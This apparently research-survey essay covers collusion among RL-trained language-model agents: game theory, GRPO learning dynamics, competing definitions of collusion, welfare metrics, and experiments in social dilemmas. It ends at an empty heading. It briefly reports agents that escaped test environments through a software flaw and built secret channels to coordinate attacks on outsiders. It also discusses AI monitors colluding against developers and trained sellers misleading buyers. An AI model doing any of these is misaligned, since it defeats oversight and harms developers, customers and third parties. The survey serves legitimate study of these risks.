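# Collusion and collectively harmful equilibria in language-model agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning

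## Background: how agents that learn from reward reach stable but harmful outcomes

A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of its situation and replies with a price, bid, message or offer, which a program then carries out. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions with higher reward than usual become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

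In the simplest form of multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent is rewarded only for its own payoff. The reward does not depend on anyone else's welfare or on how the agent obtained the payoff. Agents under this reward-only training can settle into behaviour that none of them has a reason to change, even though it leaves someone worse off, whether the agents themselves, their customers or people outside the game. Game theorists worked out most of the reasons decades before anyone trained a language model, and a market with two firms can illustrate them.

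### Two firms, one price

Two firms sell the same good. Each picks a quantity, $q_1$ or $q_2$, without seeing the other's choice. The price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the economist Antoine Cournot. Firm 1 earns

$$\pi_1 = q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2).$$

Firm 1's profit is highest where its slope with respect to $q_1$, $1 - 2q_1 - q_2$, is zero, so firm 1's best response to any $q_2$ is $q_1 = (1 - q_2)/2$. Likewise, firm 2's best response is $q_2 = (1 - q_1)/2$. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 1/3, which gives a price of 1/3 and a profit of 1/9 for each firm.

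That pair is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent sees. For a language-model agent, the weights and the prompt together make up this rule.

The firms could earn more by coordinating. A single owner of both would choose total output $Q$ to maximise $Q(1-Q)$, which gives $Q = 1/2$ and a price of 1/2. If the firms split this output evenly, each makes 1/4 and earns 1/8, an eighth more than under competition. But a firm's best response to a partner making 1/4 is to make 3/8. The price then falls to 3/8, and the firm that deviates earns 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with 0.125 in the cartel. Its partner earns 3/32, or about 0.094, which is less than under competition.

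### Repeated play and the threat of punishment

If the firms compete only once, neither has a reason to keep to the cartel output. If they compete every period and can see past quantities, each can base its output on what the other produced before. Suppose both follow a rule called a grim trigger: produce 1/4 until either firm produces a different amount, then produce 1/3 forever.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the firms care about later profits. Let a profit one period away count $\delta$ times as much as a profit now, where $\delta$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A loyal firm collects 1/8 in every period. A cheat collects 9/64 once and 1/9 ever after. Loyalty pays at least as well when

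$$\frac{1/8}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{9}{64} + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{9}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{9/64 - 1/8}{9/64 - 1/9} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 0.53.$$

The threat is credible because permanent competition is itself an equilibrium. Once it starts, neither firm gains by being the only one to stop competing. Proving this threshold is an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* (2022).

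The result also applies to a market in which traders share private knowledge of an asset's value and their orders move the price against them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studies this case. When the pricing rule stays fixed, a trader's expected profit follows the Cournot formula in different units, so a two-trader cartel again earns 9/8 of the competitive profit and needs a discount factor of at least 0.529. With three traders the threshold is 0.571. For $n$ firms it is $(n+1)^2/(n^2+6n+1)$, which is about 0.75 for ten firms and approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so large cartels that rely on this threat need very patient members.

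Other threats can sustain collusion among less patient firms. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, describes a carrot-and-stick rule. If a firm cheats, both firms produce one unit each for a single period, which drives the price to zero, and then return to 1/4 each. If either firm doesn't carry out the punishment, they repeat it. In the two-firm example, cheating raises a firm's profit by 1/64 in the current period and lowers it by 1/8 in the next, so the cartel holds for any $\delta$ of at least 1/8. Neither firm gains by skipping the punishment, because the rival's one unit is enough to keep the price at zero.

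Impatient firms can also collude partially. At $\delta = 0.3$ the grim trigger cannot hold output at 1/4 each, but it can hold it at about 0.287, which keeps roughly four fifths of the cartel's extra profit. The 9/17 threshold therefore applies only to sustaining output of 1/4 each with the grim trigger, and some collusion is still possible below it.

Producing 1/3 in every period, whatever happened before, is an equilibrium of the repeated game at every discount factor. Above 9/17, the cartel and many arrangements in between are also equilibria. Theory shows which arrangements can last, but it doesn't predict which one a pair of agents will reach, because that depends on how they learn.

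### How the agents learn

Most reinforcement learning for language models follows a policy gradient. Write $J^i$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $\theta^i$ for the weights of its model. In the form that Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use for several agents, each model moves in the direction

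$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^i_t \,\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The last factor is the change in weights that makes action $a^i_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A^i_t$ measures how much better the action did than a baseline. Training makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

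Where the baseline comes from is what separates one algorithm from another. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice, trains a second network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

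$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $k$ receives this advantage. The full objective also includes a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far in a single update, and a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

Put firm 1 in the learner's seat, hold its rival at the cartel quantity of 1/4, and let it sample four quantities:

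| Quantity tried | Profit | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (cartel) | 0.125 | −1.00 |
| 1/3 (competitive) | 0.139 | +0.88 |
| 3/8 (best cheat) | 0.141 | +1.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | −1.00 |

The update pushes the firm away from the cartel and towards the most profitable way of cheating. The push is strong even though the four profits differ by less than 0.016, because dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect among the method's biases.

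If all four samples had been 1/4, every advantage would have been zero and the firm would have learned nothing. A policy that always produces 1/4 can therefore stay at the cartel quantity indefinitely without any threat of punishment, even though producing 3/8 would earn more. Tran and Yu point out that, in general, GRPO cannot move away from a policy whose samples are all the same. An outcome can be "stable" because no agent would gain by changing, or only because the agents have stopped trying anything else during training, and these two cases need different remedies.

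For games that last many rounds, the group has to consist of whole games. Piche and colleagues start $K$ copies of a game from the same random seed, so that luck in the environment cancels out, and compare each copy with the other $K-1$:

$$A^i_{k,t} \approx G^i_{k,t} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k} G^i_{m,t}.$$

Here $G^i_{k,t}$ is agent $i$'s discounted reward from round $t$ onwards in copy $k$, and there is no division by the standard deviation. Including later rounds matters for collusion because, if a rival answers a price cut with cuts of its own, the lost reward reduces the credit for the original cut. With $\gamma = 0$, $G$ includes only the current round's reward, so the learner behaves as if $\delta$ were zero. Tran and Yu set $\gamma$ to 0.9 or more for their forward-looking learners, well above the 0.529 that a grim trigger needs, so an enforceable cartel existed for their agents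 to learn.

These formulas don't account for the other agents' learning. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, an approach that *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) calls independent learning. The environment therefore changes as the other agents learn. For example, a firm that always produces 1/4 earns 1/8 while its rival does the same, but only 3/32 once the rival learns to produce 3/8. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges no longer apply, because they assume an environment with fixed rules. It adds that independent learning often performs acceptably in practice anyway.

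In the two-firm market, when both firms make $q$, the slope of each firm's profit with respect to its own output is $1 - 3q$. This is positive at the cartel quantity of 1/4, so both firms expand until they reach 1/3, where the slope is zero. An owner of both firms would follow the slope of their combined profit, $1 - 4q$, which is zero at 1/4. The additional $-q$ is the effect of one firm's extra output on the other's profit, which is left out when each firm is trained only on its own reward.

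One might expect self-play to put the missing term back. In self-play a single policy fills every seat, so any change to the weights reaches both firms at once. But the algorithm still credits each seat with its own profit and takes the other seat's sampled actions as given. The slope remains $1 - 3q$, and copies of one model compete as if they were strangers. (A common refinement, which Piche and colleagues adopt, sometimes draws the opponent from a store of earlier copies, because an agent that has met only its latest self may do badly against older ones.)

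Shi and Zhang (2020) prove in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* that policy-gradient learners that see only their own profits converge to the Nash equilibrium exponentially fast from any starting point, if the price is linear or there are only two firms. The example satisfies both conditions, but its zero production cost is a limiting case because the proof requires costs to rise with output. The learners in the proof have no memory, so they cannot punish past behavior, and the repeated game reduces to the single-period one. The theorem does not cover a language model with the last few periods in its prompt, since that model can respond to what happened in them.

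Outside this market, even memoryless learners can fail to settle. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) constructs games in which policy-gradient learners avoid the Nash equilibrium and cycle endlessly, and in which even their average play is not an equilibrium. Some learners do account for one another's learning. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), an agent optimises its reward after the opponent's next update, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, instead of its reward under the opponent's current parameters, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. This gives the agent a reason to steer what the opponent learns.

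### Mutual defection, collusion and harmful competition

Reduce the two-firm game to two choices, the cartel quantity and the competitive one. In units of 1/144, with firm 1's profit first, the payoffs are:

| | Firm 2 makes 1/4 | Firm 2 makes 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 makes 1/4** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **Firm 1 makes 1/3** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. Each player does better by making 1/3 whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both do this than when neither does. Most writers on the game call the restrained choice cooperation and the other defection, and treat mutual defection as the failure.

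Self-interested learners can reach an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose two fishers share a lake and eat what they catch. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the hours each spends fishing, and let the catch per hour be $1 - q_1 - q_2$. The numbers are the same as in the previous example. Two self-interested learners overfish and take home 16 each, when restraint would have given them 18 each, and nobody gains from the overfishing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such cases as conflict, which it defines as any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that could be improved for some without loss to the others.

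When paying customers are added back, the payoff table and the incentives stay the same, but restraint by the sellers now harms buyers. They get 1/2 a unit at a price of 1/2, where competition would have given them 2/3 of a unit at 1/3. The sellers' cooperation is now a cartel, and the buyers it harms are not in the payoff table. In *ECO316*, a set of lectures on game theory, Osborne (2017) has pairs of participants play the dilemma in this form. Both players get 7 if they both choose "high price", and a player who alone chooses "low price" gets 10. Because cooperation can harm outsiders in this way, Hammond and colleagues treat collusion separately from conflict, as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", and note that markets are efficient because sellers compete.

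The difference matters when training agents to cooperate. One method that Piche and colleagues test gives every agent a reward equal to the sum of all the agents' payoffs. On the lake, this objective removes the overfishing. In the market, a single owner of both firms would have the same objective, so maximising it leads to the monopoly price. An evaluator who scores agents by their total payoff would record an improvement in both cases.

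Agents can also harm outsiders while competing hard with each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, let simulated audiences choose between them, and fine-tuned the model on the winners. In one of the sales runs, the trained model won about 56% of contests against the untrained version, while the share of its pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. This is a small increase from a low base, the method was not GRPO, and El and Zou did not test whether exaggeration would be a stable outcome among rival sellers. Still, if exaggeration wins customers, a seller who gives it up alone loses them, so sellers have a reason to keep misleading buyers. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy of failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) has no separate category for this, because the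 rivals neither fail to cooperate where they should nor cooperate where they should not.

Real cases can combine these harms. Piche and colleagues cite the crawlers that gather training data for language models, which sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down. The crawlers and the sites' other users all lost access. If the crawlers' operators had agreed to slow down, both groups would have gained. Customers may likewise benefit if two sellers agree to stop exaggerating, but they would not benefit if the sellers agreed on a price.

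## Deciding what counts as collusion and who is harmed

Researchers disagree about what collusion is, and one pair of trained agents can count as colluding under one definition but not under another. Five cases show where the definitions part:

- The threat cartel: two firms make 1/4 each, and each will switch to 1/3 forever if the other cheats. Their discount factor is above 9/17, so the threat works.
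- The stuck pair: two firms make 1/4 each in every period, whatever the other does, because they stopped trying anything else during training.
- The lake: two fishers limit themselves to 1/4 each under the same threat as the cartel, and eat what they catch.
- The exaggerating sellers: two rivals both mislead buyers. Neither wins customers from the other this way, but a seller who stopped alone would lose some.
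- The break-in: several agents work together to attack a company that has no part in their task.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen et al., 2026) describes a recent precedent for the break-in, an incident at OpenAI in which agents confined to test environments exploited a software flaw to build their own message channels. The agents used the channels to coordinate attacks on outsiders, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

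### Gains for some, losses for others

The usual starting point for learning agents comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. It compares two joint policies, a baseline $\pi$ and an alternative $\pi'$. Write $U^k$ for agent $k$'s expected discounted reward. The alternative is weakly collusive if some group $C$ of at least two agents gains while a separate, non-empty group $V$ loses:

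$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)\ \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)\ \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

It is strongly collusive if both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also Nash equilibria. Rose and colleagues report that the definition leaves out secrecy because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and leaves out intent because Foxabbott and colleagues did not want to assume that artificial systems intend anything.

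Under this definition, the threat cartel has no victim in the two-firm game. Each firm's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.125 and customers lose, but $C$ and $V$ are sets of players, and customers are not players. They could be added, for instance as a passive player whose reward is whatever buyers gain from trading. The threat cartel and the stuck pair are then both weakly collusive, but only the threat cartel is strongly collusive, because either firm in the stuck pair could earn more by making 3/8. The strong version implicitly involves enforcement, because when an agent could otherwise gain by leaving an arrangement, the arrangement is an equilibrium only if the others' responses take that gain away.

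The weak version is too broad. Suppose two poker players each study alone and then return to a table with a weaker third player. Both win more and the third loses more, which satisfies the inequalities even if the two have never spoken.

The inequalities can also classify competition as collusion. If the cartel is the baseline, competition is the alternative, and the game includes two customers, then moving to competition benefits both customers and harms both firms. The definition therefore counts competition as collusive, with the customers as the colluders, and even as strongly collusive if the firms are patient enough. Someone has to decide which outcome is the proper reference point before the definition gives sensible answers.

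In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), four language-model agents play either a bluffing card game or a game of harvesting apples and cleaning a river, and two of them may adopt a secret message channel or secret hints. The baseline is how the same agents play without these tools. The paper applies only the weak test, on the grounds that language models need not play equilibria and that checking for one would take a separate analysis.

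### Intent, secrecy and communication

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as "unwanted cooperation", which builds the missing judgement into the definition. They note that classic collusion is secretive and usually breaks a law or a rule, but that it is hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. Their definition also covers agents that share a goal their developers would reject, so it includes the break-in. Such cooperation also matters for AI safety, because several proposed safeguards have one AI system check another. If the two cooperate, they harm the developer, who is not a player in the game. The drawback of this breadth is that the definition gives no test for what is unwanted, or by whom.

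Some definitions of collusion include secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the system designer's intended rules, but also counts tacit coordination that grows out of shared incentives without any messages. These two parts are hard to reconcile, because tacit coordination may involve little secrecy. In the threat cartel, each firm sees the other's output every period, and only the threat, which neither firm ever has to carry out, is hidden.

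Rose and colleagues define a group as colluding when its members exchange information and this leads all of them to take an action that harms others. Without communication, they consider the agents to be merely coordinating or cooperating. The platform's operator, not the agents' rewards, determines which actions are harmful. A stricter version of the definition also requires that the agents would not have acted this way without communicating. Rose and colleagues don't use this version for most purposes because testing it requires rerunning the episode with the messages removed.

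This covers the break-in, where no player lost anything. Rose and colleagues also object to Foxabbott and colleagues' use of utilities, since a language model may not have coherent ones. That objection is weaker under reward-only training, because the developer wrote the reward down and anyone can compute $U^k$ without first deciding what utilities the model has, if any.

Watching another agent's past actions counts as communication here, so the threat cartel qualifies. The stuck pair does not qualify under the stricter version, because neither firm's output depends on what it has seen. Copies of one model are a harder case. Hammond and colleagues point out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause instead of a message, and two copies share their weights. If both open with a high price the first time they meet, their customers pay as much as if the copies had agreed on that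 price, even though they have not communicated.

### Whether collusion has to be enforced

Many economists treat punishment as a requirement for collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) adopts Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for abandoning that price. Tran and Yu likewise count an outcome between competition and the cartel as collusive only if the rivals' response makes cheating unprofitable. They accept any rule that produces such a response, including one that copies the rival's last action.

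Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use a stricter definition of collusion. The rule must prescribe a path and respond to departures from it with a punishment that is in the punisher's own interest to carry out. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that some definitions also require the firms to be aware of the punishment.

Even the plain version does not specify which departures must be unprofitable. If a firm copies its rival's last quantity and $\delta = 0.9$, a rival that raises its quantity from 1/4 to 3/8 for one period gains 0.016 immediately but loses 0.028, after discounting, when the firm copies it. A rival that raises its quantity only to 0.26 gains 0.0024 and loses 0.00225. Copying therefore deters large departures from the cartel but not small ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a related problem in simple pricing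 algorithms. The one-period price cut that researchers usually test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation gained 17.5% on average.

Opponents of the punishment requirement reply that high prices harm customers whatever policy or learning algorithm produces them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes this argument from Abada and colleagues and uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level.

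Pricing algorithms can reach collusive prices without threats in several ways. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* models two short-sighted firms that keep updating their pricing algorithms. Their prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels, although the model rules out any agreement, explicit or implicit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller whose algorithm has no swap regret, meaning that in hindsight it could not have done better by consistently replacing one price with another. Many natural responses by a second seller then lead to high prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) attributes the effect to a statistical link between learners. When the algorithms are slow to learn the payoff from competing, both rate joint restraint more highly.

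Some economists call such results "spurious" collusion to distinguish them from genuine collusion, which is enforced. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, however, calls the mechanism it describes "truly tacit collusion". According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), the term "collusion" covers at least three phenomena.

The definition of collusion affects how we interpret field evidence. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations. They take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. If the definition requires punishment, the higher margins are not enough evidence, because they do not show how one station would respond if the other cut its price.

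Much of the dispute comes from using the word "collusion" both to estimate damage and to choose a remedy. Estimating damage requires knowing the prices, while choosing a remedy requires knowing what keeps them high. For example, a few forced trials of 3/8 during training might break up the stuck pair, since the firm would discover that cheating is profitable. In the threat cartel, the same trials would teach the firm that cheating is unprofitable.

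Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, try to define both what counts as collusion and who is harmed, but their informal and formal definitions differ. Informally, agents collude when they sustain payoffs above the Nash level at the expense of a third party whose welfare falls below its Nash level. The formal definition requires a non-trivial "simple penal code", which is a planned path of play with a credible punishment path for each player who leaves it. It also requires third-party welfare to be lower on the planned path than under competition. The formal definition adds punishment and drops the requirement that the agents gain.

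The stuck pair is collusive according to the wording but not the mathematics. The reverse is also possible. Suppose two firms produce only 1/8 each because if either departs from this, the price will be zero for two periods. This threat deters departures when $\delta$ is above about 0.64. Each firm earns 0.094, less than under competition, but the arrangement still meets the formal definition because customers lose.

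Here is how the main definitions sort the five cases, if the game includes customers as players:

| Case | Gains and losses (weak) | The same, with both outcomes equilibria (strong) | Punishment alone | Punishment and a harmed third party | Communication leading to harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat cartel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuck pair | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lake | No | No | Yes | No | No |
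| Exaggerating sellers | No | No | No | No | Only if they picked it up from each other |
| Break-in | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Cartels and fishing treaties can both punish members who break the agreement, so punishment alone cannot distinguish them. Sellers who exaggerate can leave buyers worse off without gaining anything jointly, so nearly every definition of collusion misses them. The most workable definition for screening trained agents is joint conduct by which two or more agents gain at others' expense, compared with a stated baseline. Punishment can then be reported as a separate finding, as can harm to outsiders that brings the agents no joint gain.

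### Measuring the harm

In the two-firm market, customers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. With total output $Q$ and a price of $1-Q$, it equals $S = Q^2/2$. Joint profit is $\Pi = Q(1-Q)$. Total welfare is the sum of the two, $T = Q - Q^2/2$, and is highest at $Q = 1$, where the price is zero.

| | Best total ($Q=1$) | Competition ($Q=2/3$) | Cartel ($Q=1/2$) |
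|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' surplus | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| Joint profit | 0.000 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Total welfare | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.375 |
| Shortfall from the best total | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.125 |

The most direct measure is the change in third-party welfare. Sivachandran and Paleja discount it over time,

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} w(q(t)),$$

where $w(q(t))$ is the third party's welfare in period $t$ when the agents play $q(t)$. With customers as the third party, the cartel costs them 0.097 per period, or 0.97 in total at $\delta = 0.9$. The firms together gain 0.028 per period, so customers lose 3.5 for every 1 that the firms gain.

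A second approach measures the shortfall from the best possible total, $T^* - T$. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) uses such a shortfall as a training penalty in social dilemmas, and *Colosseum* (2026) measures collusion among cooperating agents by regret, a related quantity. This approach needs no competitive benchmark, which helps in settings without a natural one. But ordinary competition between two firms already produces a shortfall of 0.056, so a positive shortfall alone does not indicate collusion.

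Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, define the price of collusion as total welfare under competition divided by total welfare under collusion:

$$\text{PoC} = \frac{T^{\text{Nash}}}{T^{\text{collusive}}} = \frac{0.444}{0.375} \approx 1.19.$$

The ratio is based on total welfare, which includes the firms' profits, so they are wrong to describe a value above 1 as the proportional loss that collusion imposes on consumers. In the example, total welfare falls by 16%, while consumer surplus falls by 44%.

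In Zai and Berry's own market, the price of collusion can drop below 1. Wireless providers share a radio band, and each additional user slows the service for the rest. In the simplest case, at price $p$ people join until the last user's valuation equals price plus congestion, $1 - X = p + X$, which gives $X = (1-p)/2$ users. Competition drives the price to zero and overcrowds the band. Customers' surplus, $X^2/2$, is then 0.125 and revenue is zero. At a price of 1/3, surplus falls to 0.056, but revenue rises to 0.111 and the total to 0.167, so the price of collusion is $0.125/0.167 = 0.75$.

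Zai and Berry report that their trained agents reached a ratio of about 0.886, which they describe as a slight improvement in social welfare. A price of about 0.07 would produce that ratio. Customers lose surplus at any price above zero, and at 0.07 they lose 14% of it.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* looks at how evenly the rewards fall. Let $W_1, \dots, W_n$ be the total scores of the $n$ players. The measure adds up the score gaps, counting each pair of players once, and compares them with the sum of all scores:

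$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} \left|W_i - W_j\right|}{n\,(W_1 + \dots + W_n)}.$$

Equality is 1 when all scores are equal. In the card game, it was 0.741 without tools, 0.595 with the secret channel and 0.694 with secret hints. In the river game, the values were 0.937, 0.670 and 0.786, in the same order. The measure works in these games because the victims are fellow players who started in the same position as the colluders.

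The equality measure $E$ fails on the cartel because the two firms earn the same as each other both before and after they collude, so $E$ stays at 1. If the customers count as one additional player, $E$ rises from 0.83 to 1, because the cartel leaves each firm and the customers as a group with 0.125. If the customers count as a hundred people who share their surplus equally, $E$ falls from 0.52 to 0.35.

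### Choices that change the answer

The baseline can matter as much as the agents' behaviour. If the two firms set prices instead of quantities, and customers buy from the cheaper one, competition drives the price to zero, and the same cartel's price of collusion rises from 1.19 to 1.33. Zai and Berry's agents, which set prices in this market without congestion, charged about 0.24 on average. That is well above the competitive price of zero when firms choose prices, but below the 1/3 when they choose quantities.

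Using the agents' earlier behaviour as the baseline avoids this theoretical choice but can hide a cartel. Tran and Yu started from a small language model that priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned only 0.13 times the competitive profit. After training against a rival that copied its last price, two copies of the model earned cartel profits. Sellers earned more and customers paid less than with the untrained model, so by this baseline there was no victim and no weak collusion, even though customers were worse off than under competition.

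Who counts as an outsider is a separate decision, and Tran and Yu's trading market shows how much it can matter. Informed and uninformed traders buy and sell there, and a market maker sets the price and takes the other side of the net order. One party's gain is another's loss, so trading profits across all three groups always sum to zero. The shortfall is therefore zero for any cartel, and the price of collusion is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

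The harm appears only in how gains and losses are divided among the market's participants. When the pricing rule stays fixed, as in Tran and Yu's main experiments with language models, a two-trader cartel earns 0.059 more per period, in the model's units, than the two traders would earn together by competing. The market maker pays the whole difference, and the uninformed traders lose exactly as much as they would under competition. An evaluator who protects only the uninformed traders would therefore find no harm. In a real market, a market maker who kept losing money would adjust its prices, which would pass some of the cost to the uninformed traders.

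Adding up gains and losses also involves a value judgement, because total welfare gives a unit of profit the same weight as a unit of customers' surplus. At a price of 1/3 in the shared band, collusion is an improvement only if profit gets at least five eighths of the weight of customers' surplus. In the two-firm market, the cartel would be an improvement only if profit got at least 3.5 times the weight of customers' surplus.

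An evaluator also needs a rule for deciding whether the colluders benefit. Suppose the cartel splits its output unevenly, with one firm producing 0.30 and the other 0.20. Joint profit is still 0.250 and customers still lose 0.097, but the smaller firm earns 0.100, less than the 0.111 it would earn under competition. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition requires every colluder to gain, so it no longer applies unless the larger firm pays the smaller one at least the missing 0.011 and the evaluator counts that payment.

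## What reward alone teaches language agents in social dilemmas

The simplest setting for studying reward-only training is a social dilemma with two players and no customers, because all the harm falls on the agents and appears in their own scores. Piche and colleagues trace the finding that small neural networks do badly in this setting to Sandholm and Crites, who in 1996 trained such networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and mostly got players that always defect. The original 2018 conference paper on opponent-learning awareness found the same with policy gradients, but also found that two learners that anticipate each other's updates can arrive at tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The 2017 conference paper *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* studied games in which selfishness is spread over many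 moves instead of one labelled choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) continues that line of work by having a language model compose the players' policies.

In experiments by Piche and colleagues, reward-only training removed the advantage that language models might have been expected to have over small networks in social dilemmas. A small network starts from nothing, while a language model has already learned from a great deal of human text, and its developers have usually trained it to be considerate.

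### Three games for two players

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, played for ten rounds. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The prompt omits the game's name and labels the two actions A and B, because the game probably appears in the models' training data.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent, and both can see all the values. The agents always disagree about at least one kind, although the whole collection is worth the same to both. Each then names the number of items it wants to keep. If the claims $p_a$ and $p_b$ on a pile of ten add up to more than ten, the game divides the pile in proportion to the claims, so agent $a$ receives

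$$q_a = \frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a + p_b)}.$$

Trust-and-Split applies the same rule to a single pile of ten coins and adds conversation. Each agent privately receives a rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, in which it can lie about its hand, and then submits its claim. Both agents see the hands and claims before the next round, which immediately exposes any lie.

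Under this rule, claiming more never gets an agent fewer items, whatever the other agent claims. Claiming everything is therefore the safe choice within a single round, but it wastes a lot of value. Suppose both agents claim all ten coins. Each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one agent and 5 to the other. If the agent that values the coins less had claimed nothing, it would have given up 5 points and the other would have gained 50. Each agent values the coins more equally often, so if they did this every round, both would average 50 points a round instead of 27.5.

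| Points per agent per round | Both greedy | Best joint play | Cooperator against greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 0 against 5 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 68.3 against 141.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 17.5 against 50.6 |

The last entry comes from trained agents because nobody can write a fixed cooperative strategy for a game with free conversation. Piche and colleagues trained their cooperative agents using the sum of both players' payoffs as the reward.

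### Training and results

Luck complicates training because an agent with the winning hand earns ten times as much from the same coins, so comparing unrelated games would mostly measure luck. Comparing only whole games that share a random seed keeps the hands or item values the same within each group, and it takes far less compute than sampling many replies at every turn.

Some noise remains even with a shared seed, because the rival's choices still differ between copies, and so do the histories after the first round. An agent can get credit in round five for having a trusting partner, whatever it did in that round. Each copy's baseline comes only from the other copies, so these errors average out over many games. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the agents' choices are random, so sharing a seed changes nothing. But in Trust-and-Split, the average payoff fell from 41.3 to 27.0 when Piche and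 colleagues removed the shared seeds from Advantage Alignment, their method for teaching reciprocity.

Four open-weight models of four to eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, were each trained in self-play and rewarded only for their own points. Every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above it and drifted down. In Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models rose above it for a while and then fell back, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. The trained agents in Split No-Comm claimed as much as they could of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. Across eight training runs of Qwen-2.5-7B, each agent earned 27.5 points this way, with no measurable variation.

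Agents still learned to play greedily when Piche and colleagues removed two obvious possible causes. The first was a known final round, which gives agents a reason to defect in that round and then in the one before. Making the number of rounds random made no difference. The second was that each agent played only against its latest copy. With earlier copies mixed in as opponents, agents still became greedy in all three runs of each game.

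The prompt may contribute, because in Split No-Comm it tells each agent to maximise its own total and describes the rounds as "independent", which does little to encourage reciprocity.

### Why the gradient favours defection

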